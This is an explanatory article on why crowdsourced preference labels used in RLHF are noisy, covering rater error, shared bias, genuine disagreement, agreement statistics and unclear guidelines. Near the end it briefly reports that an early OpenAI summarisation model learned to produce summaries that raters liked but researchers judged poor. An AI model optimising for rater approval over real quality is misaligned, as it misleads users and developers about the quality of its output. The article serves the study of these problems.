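# Causes of noise in crowdsourced preference labels: guidelines, fatigue, pay, superficial cues and chatbot use

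## What is a preference label, and what counts as noise in it?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, buy these labels in large numbers and use them to train their models to give answers that people like, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Language models now supply many of these judgements, but Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

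Raters, the people who give the labels, misread things, get tired and fall for answers that merely look good. They also want different things from an answer. All of this is commonly called "noise", but the cause of a bad label matters because collecting more labels fixes only some of these problems.

### From one choice to a trained model

For example, a rater might read two answers to the prompt "Why is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and pick one. Answer 1 says in two sentences that Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital, and that the new federation settled the quarrel by building a city between them. Answer 2 has five paragraphs, with headings. It covers the same rivalry, the choice of the site in 1908 and the competition for the city's design, but it dates parliament's move to Canberra to 1937, ten years too late.

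The choice becomes one row in a dataset. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the row usually holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. It does not record who chose, how long they looked or why they chose that answer, and it often omits how strong the preference was. In an early Anthropic project, raters used an eight-step scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the developers reduced each judgement to a win or loss before training.

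Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how preference labels were used to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods were later used for ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the team split every ranking into pairs. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can affect 36 labels. The team used the labels from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm shifted the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. This stage used no human labels, but if the raters had favoured long answers, the reward model would have scored long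 answers higher and the language model would gradually have learned to favour them too.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. They commonly model the rater's choice with the same formula.

### The Bradley-Terry model

That formula comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

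P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average loss, where the loss for each label is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). When the model scores one response two points above the other, the loss is 0.13 for a label that agrees and 2.13 for one that disagrees. A wrong label on a clear-cut pair therefore changes the scores more than a wrong label on a close one.

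*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are never circular, a single number captures how good an answer is, only the difference between two numbers matters, and it makes no difference which rater does the comparing. Real people violate these assumptions. A rater may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for brevity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such circular preferences to different qualities deciding different comparisons. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that preferences also drift while people are labelling and shift with the framing of the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the formula a local approximation and notes that real labels also reflect factors such as fatigue, instructions and expertise.

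The formula assumes that raters err often when two answers are close and almost never when one is far better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing and simulated robotic agents on human comparisons of short video clips. They added a 10% chance that the rater picks at random, because people make some mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, raters choose even a far better clip at most 95% of the time.

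The assumption most relevant to the study of noise is that all raters share one set of scores. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two coffee drinkers, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. When the dataset did not show who had made each choice, a model fitted to the pooled choices produced lukewarm coffee, which neither of them wanted. In a similar experiment with text, one artificial rater liked short sentences and another liked long ones, and the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either would have. The raters' tastes were opposed by design, so the experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it happens among real raters.

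Some variants of the formula account for differences between raters. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that give each rater a reliability number. The number is positive for a trustworthy rater, zero for one whose choices carry no information, and negative for one who reliably picks the worse answer. These models need a dataset that records which rater gave each label.

Without that, we cannot tell from the scores why labels differ. Suppose 100 raters compare the two Canberra answers and 75 choose answer 1. The best-fitting lead for answer 1 is 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3), whether the other 25 clicked the wrong button, were misled by the length of answer 2, or really wanted the history. More pairwise data does not help much. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the types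 of rater who made them, which requires rankings of three or more answers.

### Who the raters are

Crowdworkers do small online tasks through open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) had crowdworkers do a related labelling task, judging whether a question called for a subjective or value-based response. They recruited 86 people on Prolific and paid each $4 for a survey that took under ten minutes. The survey had ten questions and one control question to catch inattentive participants. The researchers excluded the six people who failed the control question.

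Contractors work on a project for longer, often through a firm that supplies data to AI companies. OpenAI hired about 40 for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. They had to do well on a screening test, and then received training, detailed written instructions and a chat room for questions. For the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent Scale AI instructions and about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. According to Lambert, a small contract of this sort now lasts around six weeks and costs about $500,000, and the buyer can expect to throw out a good part of the early batches.

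*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that professional workforces of this second type produce the data for the most popular models. Findings about crowdworkers therefore do not automatically apply to the people who label data for those models. Contractors do not always work slowly and carefully, either. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, typically spending three to five seconds on each pair.

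### Random error, systematic bias and genuine disagreement

Suppose that most raters who knew about the wrong date would choose answer 1 on Canberra, and consider three people who chose answer 2.

One of the raters meant to choose answer 1 but clicked the wrong button. This is random error, which doesn't affect what the next rater will do and tends to cancel out over many pairs.

Another rater never checked the date. He assumed the response was thorough because it had five paragraphs with headings. This is systematic bias because every rater sees the same length and headings, which can push many of them the same way.

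The last annotator did notice that 1937 was wrong, but she considers it a small fault beside a proper account of the rivalry. A colleague who also noticed it thinks a wrong year ruins the answer. They disagree, and neither has made a mistake unless the guidelines say whether the correct year or the account of the rivalry should count for more.

One way to tell these cases apart is to give the rater the facts and let them choose again. Raters will correct a misclick or a label that depended on an unchecked date, but they will still differ over how much a wrong year matters. The test can't show why someone who learns of the error still picks the longer answer. They may value what the extra paragraphs contain or just like long answers, and the label is the same in both cases.

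### When disagreement carries information

Kraus and Kroll define noise as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label of a piece of data". The definition works only where a true label exists, and their argument starts from there. They sort labelling tasks on a scale that they take from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999):

- *Manifest content* lies on the surface, like the number of times the name Susan occurs in a document. There is one right answer, and disagreement means that somebody got it wrong.
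- *Latent pattern content* allows good definitions in the guidelines but still leaves some reasonable doubt, as when people say what an unclear photograph shows.
- *Latent projective content* requires raters to draw on their own background and beliefs, for example to decide whether a remark is sexist.

The closer a task is to the projective end, the more its disagreements count as signal, which researchers should keep and analyse. Kraus and Kroll also warn against forcing agreement with ever stricter rules. They retell the story of a UCLA study that put so much emphasis on consistent labels for television violence that it placed *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed on a classification that hardly any viewer would have accepted.

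A choice between two chatbot answers covers more than one point on this scale. If one answer has parliament moving in 1927 and the other in 1937, the rater has to decide with one click both which year is right, which is a matter of fact, and whether a wrong year outweighs a good explanation, which depends on what the rater values.

It is still unclear how much of the disagreement in a real dataset is signal, and the paper offers little evidence on this. Kraus and Kroll themselves reject the view that every label in a subjective task is equally valid, because people lose concentration on those tasks too. In their own case study, they based the choice between two content filters on the average response to each of 50 questions. A developer who needs a single score for each answer has to combine responses in a similar way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects to calling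 such a score "human preference" because, once raters differ, it reflects the rule used to combine their labels. The survey finds the same problem in DPO.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to three sources.

- *Data:* the text is ambiguous, lacks context or leaves the answer uncertain. The Canberra prompt does not make clear whether the user wants a reason or a history.
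- *Task:* this covers unclear guidelines, the interface, the rating scale and the order of the items, and also fatigue and working conditions.
- *Annotator* (their word for a rater): personal values and group background belong here, and so do inconsistency and labels that people choose in order to earn more.

The sources interact, since the same text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another. Xu and Jurgens also mark each source as systematic or random variation, because a model can learn only from variation with some structure. Their "systematic" category includes considered views of what makes an answer good as well as biases such as a liking for headings, so the taxonomy is useful for locating a cause but not for deciding whether to correct it. They concede that the sources are sometimes hard to separate, and that an apparent difference of perspective may be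 partly confusion or fatigue.

### What happens when labels are pooled

The standard way to deal with unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority answer. Suppose the guidelines determine which answer is right, and each of three raters is right on 75% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.75³, or 42.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 42.2%. The majority is therefore right 84.4% of the time.

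Now suppose the same cue misleads all three raters on the same quarter of the pairs. Each rater is still right 75% of the time, but the majority vote is no more accurate, because all three choose the wrong answer on those pairs. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which a shared cue misleads everyone on 10% of the pairs and the other mistakes are independent. Individual accuracy is 75% in every case.

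| Number of raters | Majority right: independent mistakes | Majority right: shared cue on 10% of pairs | Majority right: shared cue on 25% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 83.3% | 75% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 86.8% | 75% |
| 9 | 95.1% | 89.2% | 75% |

With three raters, the in-between case is hard to tell from the independent one. The gap widens as the panel grows, because the in-between case can never pass 90%. Something similar happens when each pair has only one rater. The reward model fits one scoring function to all the comparisons, so scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but a bias that raters share does not.

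When raters genuinely disagree, there is no right answer for a majority vote to approach. If 60% of people prefer answer 1, adding raters only makes answer 1 more certain to win, and the majority label leaves out the preference of the other 40%. Majorities can also be wrong about facts. Xu and Jurgens note that true experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks. The one rater in three who knows that parliament moved in 1927 is outvoted.

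A developer can't reliably tell from the raters' agreement which of these situations applies. If the raters in the example make independent mistakes, any two of them choose the same answer on 62.5% of pairs. They agree on every pair if one cue misleads them all on a quarter of the pairs, but their majority vote is then less accurate than when their mistakes are independent.

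## How often do raters disagree, and what does that show?

In most published preference datasets, two people who compare the same pair of answers choose the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Researchers call this rate of agreement inter-annotator agreement and often cite it as a sign of label quality. It is a reliable sign only if every pair has a right answer and raters make their mistakes independently.

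### Agreement in well-known datasets

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, reports some of the best-documented early figures on rater agreement. Hired raters compared summaries of Reddit posts for an hourly wage, after training on a shared set of comparisons. They kept the job only if they worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. Two raters agreed on 72% of pairs, close to the 73% agreement between researchers.

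OpenAI ran the InstructGPT project in much the same way, and Ouyang and colleagues report that its raters agreed with each other at almost the same rate. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors. This group didn't take the screening test or produce any training data, and its members agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters did.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers spot-checked the crowdworkers' writing but not their labels, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later compared the crowdworkers' choices with their own, they found about 63% agreement, which they called poor.

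The raters in these three projects judged models much weaker than today's, and Anthropic's researchers expected the best answer to become harder to pick out as answers improved. Among later datasets, *Safe RLHF* (2023) used crowdworkers, and *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, used university students. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people in a graduate computer science course relabel 720 pairs from the Anthropic data, with two people labeling each pair.

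| Year | Source | Who is compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (history) | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two raters, training data | 72% |
| 2020 (history) | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Rater and researcher, one subset | 77% |
| 2020 (history) | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two researchers, same subset | 73% |
| 2022 (history) | Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened raters | 72.6% |
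| 2022 (history) | Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters from the unscreened group | 77.3% |
| 2022 (history) | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Crowdworker and researcher | about 63% |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one label for helpfulness and safety together | 61.7% |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, separate labels | 69.0% helpfulness, 66.5% safety |
| 2024 | *RMB* | Students | 70% helpfulness, 86% harmlessness |
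| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two students, with "no preference" allowed | 59% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had three options, which makes an exact match harder, and they chose opposite answers on only 19% of pairs. Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are. In the summarisation project, the weakest raters agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, while the best raters agreed with them on about 85% of the easiest. A company could therefore raise its agreement figure by choosing easier pairs.

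The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed less when one label had to cover both helpfulness and safety. Some of their disagreement was probably about which should count more.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can mislead when raters give nearly everything the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label, then

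κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so it can be low even when raters usually agree. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, contains an extreme example. On one check of the test materials, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010. Both used the same verdict for almost every item, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement.

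This problem is smaller for preference pairs, because raters usually choose the first and second answers about equally often. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement. An agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), with 40,476 comparisons, reports a much higher kappa of 0.890. This is a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between two ratings much more than small ones, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.46. Kappa also depends heavily on which labels researchers exclude. Dsouza and Kovatchev got a weighted kappa of 0.43 on all their pairs and 0.72 after dropping the 13% on which the two raters differed most.

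### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each of two raters finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that raters do better than chance, gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, so roughly one label in six is wrong. Agreement of 63% implies that each rater is right about 75% of the time, so roughly one label in four is wrong.

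The second result needs correcting because the formula assumes that both people are equally accurate, while Anthropic's 63% is how often crowdworkers agreed with researchers. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be right only 63% of the time. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would be right 66% of the time.

The summarisation data can be used to check the formula. Raters who agree with each other 72% of the time should each be right on 83% of pairs, and a majority vote of three should be right on 92%. A researcher who is also right on 83% should agree with the majority vote 78% of the time. The actual agreement was 77%, up from 72% for single labels.

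That is a close match, but it is not evidence that the raters made mistakes, because differences in preference could produce the same agreement rate. If nobody erred and 83% of people preferred the same answer on every pair, the calculation would be identical, with p now standing for the share of people in the majority. If opinion split 60 to 40 on every pair, two people would agree 52% of the time, and the formula would give an error rate of 40% even though every label was correct.

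Shared bias instead makes the formula overestimate accuracy. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers that included web links, even when the links did not work. Two raters who both choose an answer because of a dead link agree with each other, which raises the estimate. In the earlier example, raters are right 75% of the time but share a misleading cue on 10% of pairs. Any two of them agree 75% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 85%.

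Uneven difficulty also inflates the estimate. If half the pairs are obvious and raters guess on the other half, their accuracy and agreement are again both 75%, and the formula again estimates their accuracy at 85%.

The OpenAI researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Many of their disagreements therefore did not come from fixed tastes. Someone may have missed an error that a colleague then pointed out. People can also reach agreement because one of them gives way, so the 95% does not measure how often they were right.

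### Asking the same rater twice

A more direct way to find random error is to show a rater the same pair again after they have forgotten their first choice. The table shows three imaginary groups of raters.

| What lies behind the labels | Two raters agree | One rater repeats their own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater errs at random on 16% of pairs | 73% | 73% |
| Nobody errs, but on every pair 16% of people firmly prefer the other answer | 73% | 100% |
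| One cue misleads everyone on 16% of pairs | 100% | 100% |

The first two groups look the same until the raters judge the same pairs again. But a retest cannot separate a firm preference from a firm bias, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choices both times.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, recommend checking raters' consistency by repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate adds only $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They say that judging one rater's consistency requires at least 15 to 20 repeats, and that current preference datasets typically lack repeated items.

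The OpenAI summarisation team checked for drift by repeatedly adding the same type of comparison to new batches. The share of raters who preferred each side stayed roughly constant, so the group's overall preferences were stable, but individual raters could still have changed their minds in opposite directions.

Dsouza and Kovatchev came closer to retesting individuals. They had students choose between two answers in one task and, at a different time, score each of the same answers from 1 to 5. They then turned the scores into choices and compared the two sets. A student's two choices matched exactly on 60% of pairs, hardly more than the 59% for two different students. Outright reversals were less common within one student, at 12% of pairs, than between two students, at 19%. The change of task could account for some of the reversals, so the result is at best a rough guide to what a true retest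 would find.

The pairs that raters disagreed about most also differed between the two task formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If some pairs were impossible to judge, raters should have disagreed about them in both formats.

### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether raters have a preference at all before deciding how to combine their labels. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 survey research, which found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost uncorrelated. He called these answers *non-attitudes*. People without an opinion still answer because they want to be cooperative or do not want to look ignorant.

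With a *constructed preference*, the person does form a view, but only when asked, and from whatever comes to mind. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. A rater might prefer the short answer about Canberra after an hour of reading long ones, and the long answer the next morning.

Collecting more labels cannot reveal a preference that nobody has. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose dropping non-attitudes (answers with no real preference behind them) or giving them less weight, and changing how the question is asked when raters form their preferences while answering. They also warn that some raters are consistent but answer a different question from the one intended. For example, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, and each will repeat their own answers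 on a retest.

Their first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures to read or understand the task, and one as a real but unsettled view.

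These cases show that such labels exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose them for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified cases as non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges were put in that category.

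The paper gives conflicting estimates of how common inconsistency is. For similar items in PRISM, the main text reports 19.9% and an appendix reports 54.9%. Both figures are based on scores, not choices between two answers, and a rater who scores an answer 100 one day and 50 another may still prefer it to the alternative both times.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific scored the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at three pairs of requests they considered equivalent and found that 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

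One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. In one pair, both requests are about how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one includes "without exploiting them". A careful rater could score them differently for that reason.

Li and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in the same dataset to differences in people's values, but their evidence gives this limited support. Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27.3%. Much of the variation remains unexplained and could reflect both noise and personal views that the questionnaires missed.

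### Does filtering inconsistent raters change the result?

Removing the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), according to the appendix of the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues. The paper reports 18.6%, which the appendix counts do not support. Another 11 verdicts change when only the inconsistent raters are kept. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, but neither filter alone changes that many verdicts.

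Even the lower figure comes from unusual data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, where a small shift in the scores can change the majority. And because the raters were judging requests, the result does not show how often filtering would change a choice between two answers.

The measure of inconsistency is also a problem. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each rater's scores varied across different requests on the same theme, relative to a random baseline for that rater, rather than having raters score the same request twice. By this measure, a rater who gives every request about self-harm the same score looks perfectly consistent, while one who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for instructions looks less consistent, even though the second rater may be paying closer attention.

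The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so filtering out less consistent raters makes the pooled verdicts stricter. If making careful distinctions lowers a rater's consistency score, the stricter verdicts are not necessarily better.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. In the OpenAI summarisation project, removing the raters who agreed less often with the researchers did not help. Labels that raters marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

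## Do unclear guidelines make raters disagree?

If the guidelines do not make clear what "better" means, two careful raters can follow them and choose opposite answers. Researchers know less about how often this happens, because they have mostly looked for signs of it in finished datasets and have rarely given different guidelines to different raters.

### How an instruction leaves the choice open

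The simplest gap in guidelines is an undefined word. In MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers, one prompt asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. The first answer says no, and the second says the question is still open. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), one rater preferred the first answer and another the second.

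Suppose the instruction was to choose the more helpful answer. One rater might pick the first because the user asked a yes-or-no question and it gives a definite answer. The other might think that nobody knows, and pick the second because it tells the user so. We don't know whether the two real raters reasoned this way, but both would have followed the instruction. A rule such as "where experts disagree, prefer the answer that makes this clear" would have led both to pick the second answer.

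Guidelines also define the same word in different ways. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) point out in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* that papers on summarisation give raters very different descriptions of a good summary. They cite an analysis of such guidelines that found over 200 variations in terminology.

Even clear criteria can conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that could reply "Take an aspirin" or "See a doctor". The first reply is more helpful, while the second does more to refer people to experts. If the guidelines ask for both and do not rank them, each rater has to decide which matters more. Raters would face the same problem with the two answers about Canberra even if both had the right date, because one is brief and the other is complete.

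Sometimes the prompt itself is unclear. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer was a first-person introduction from a robust, scalable server, and the other was a command line ready for input. The rater has to guess which the user wanted. Guidelines can't settle what the user intended, but they can include instructions for unclear cases. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to infer the intention as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

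### How often criteria conflict

Buyl and colleagues tried to count the conflicts in two datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from a project that had collected rules for chatbots from the public. For each principle separately, they had the language model GPT-4o say which of the two answers followed it better, or that neither did. Each pair then fell into one of three groups:

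- *Consensus:* at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other.
- *Conflict:* at least two principles favour different answers.
- *Indifference:* no principle favours either answer.

In 15% to 20% of the pairs, the principles conflicted. Anthropic's raters usually favored principles such as rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism over "be helpful" and "protect free speech", but they did not favor any principle every time. Individual raters could have been inconsistent, or each could have had a firm ranking that differed from other raters' rankings, and the combined labels do not show which.

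The human label went against a consensus on 28.9% of such pairs in the Anthropic data and on 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The raters never received the list of 21 principles, so they could not have ignored it, and some may have had a good reason that was not on the list. GPT-4o can also misjudge which answer follows a principle better. When GPT-4o chose between the answers itself, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but its own judgements formed that consensus.

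The 15% to 20% figure is also specific to this list, and a longer list would probably produce more conflicts. Still, conflicts are common enough to affect a dataset, even though most pairs do not contain one.

### What do raters disagree about?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the causes. The researchers obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been public only in pooled form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers and 189 raters recruited on Prolific. Raters could call a pair a tie, or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and roughly 1,000 raters from Scale AI. Three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out each person's preference from the difference between their two scores.

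Zhang and colleagues called a pair of answers "diverging" if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred the first answer and at least one other significantly preferred the second. These disagreements are hard to explain by the two answers being nearly equal.

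To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers independently coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their codings agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
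|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
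| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Differences in style were the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Raters tend to favour long answers on the whole, but they often disagreed about how much detail was right. Refusals mattered mainly in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Each column is based on so few pairs that a figure such as 38% could easily be off by ten points.

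Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater error. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers without asking the raters. In their example about gold and silver necklaces, one answer has 356 words and the other has 53. The raters may have disagreed because they prefer different lengths, but a rater may also have stopped reading. None of the ten categories is for careless or mistaken raters. The "Errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed and others may have noticed and forgiven.

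The researchers also coded only pairs that raters disagreed on. Many of the pairs that raters agreed on presumably differ in length and format too. Without knowing how many, we can't tell how much these differences raise the chance of disagreement.

The table is still useful for judging what guidelines could change. Guidelines could specify how to treat ambiguous prompts, how much detail to reward and when a refusal is right. They could also include an instruction to check facts, which would catch some of the errors. They could hardly settle which of two poems about refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" is better.

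### What reward models do with these pairs

If people are split between two answers, a reward model should ideally give the answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on each dataset and scoring 500 held-out pairs. The gap between the two scores was about as large on pairs where raters diverged as on pairs with a clear favourite.

A model trained to predict the pooled 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2 gave the two answers in a pair scores that differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on the better answer, and by 0.86 points when most raters saw a tie. On diverging pairs the average gap was 1.22 points, about halfway between those figures. It was 1.34 points even on the most divisive pairs, where each answer had a rater who significantly preferred it.

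The researchers then checked whether a small gap could identify the divisive pairs. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair would look more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The standard models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49. A small gap may just mean everyone found the two answers equally good. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label made little difference.

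Results were better with a model that predicts both each answer's average score and how widely people's opinions of it vary. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it matched the standard models at predicting which answer raters preferred. Another model, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results are modest, but they show that some of the disagreement is predictable from the text, so random slips can't be its only cause.

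Replacing the raters with a language model (an LLM judge) doesn't remove the problem. In MultiPref, an LLM judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the pairs where raters' preferences diverged, about as often as on pairs with a clear favourite (73.1%). On a separate set of ambiguous prompts, an LLM judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings, and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. Both approaches are reasonable, but if a developer wants the model to ask, this judge would tend to favour the wrong answers.

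### The same answers in two task formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev had students compare answers and also score them one at a time, and deliberately left "quality" undefined. The students had an hour of training, with examples that touched on helpfulness, harmlessness and invented facts, but were not told how much weight to give each.

The students agreed with each other about equally well in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.43 for the choices and 0.48 for the scores. This counts against the common view that people compare two answers more consistently than they score one. The items they disagreed on strongly were mostly different in the two formats. The overlap was 0.25, which is not far above the 0.1 to 0.2 expected by chance, given that students were at least three points apart on about one item in ten in each format.

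Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every condition, and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. The low overlap fits that view. A student who scores a single answer asks whether it is good enough, while a student who compares two answers has to decide which one's faults matter more. But carelessness could also produce low overlap. Each item had only two raters, so one slip was enough to make an item look ambiguous in one format and not in the other.

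The researchers also combined the labels from both formats. On the pairs that had caused the most disagreement in the choice format, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that works like kappa but allows more than two labels per item, rose from −0.69 to −0.11. Zero means no agreement beyond chance, so raters still disagreed about these pairs. Alpha was bound to rise anyway, because the researchers had picked the pairs for extreme disagreement in the choice labels, and the added labels had not been selected that way.

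Gooding and colleagues changed the task format for six trained raters at Google who had judged summaries for at least six months. The raters had been choosing the best of five summaries. In the new format, they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked and could highlight words to see where a summary overlapped with the original. Average agreement (kappa) fell from almost 0.6 to about 0.45. It recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so part of the drop probably came from using an unfamiliar tool. Since the question and the tool changed together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

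Both studies show that labels depend on the form of the question as well as the wording of the guidelines, but neither compared vague guidelines with precise ones.

### What real projects have told their raters

In the 2020 follow-up to its first experiments with summaries, from 2019, OpenAI reported that the earlier raters had judged quality differently from the researchers. The model had therefore learned to write summaries that the raters liked but the researchers considered fairly poor. The team trained and screened raters more closely for the follow-up, but still attributed much of the remaining noise to comparisons that were "quite difficult and subjective", in a passage that Gooding and colleagues quote.

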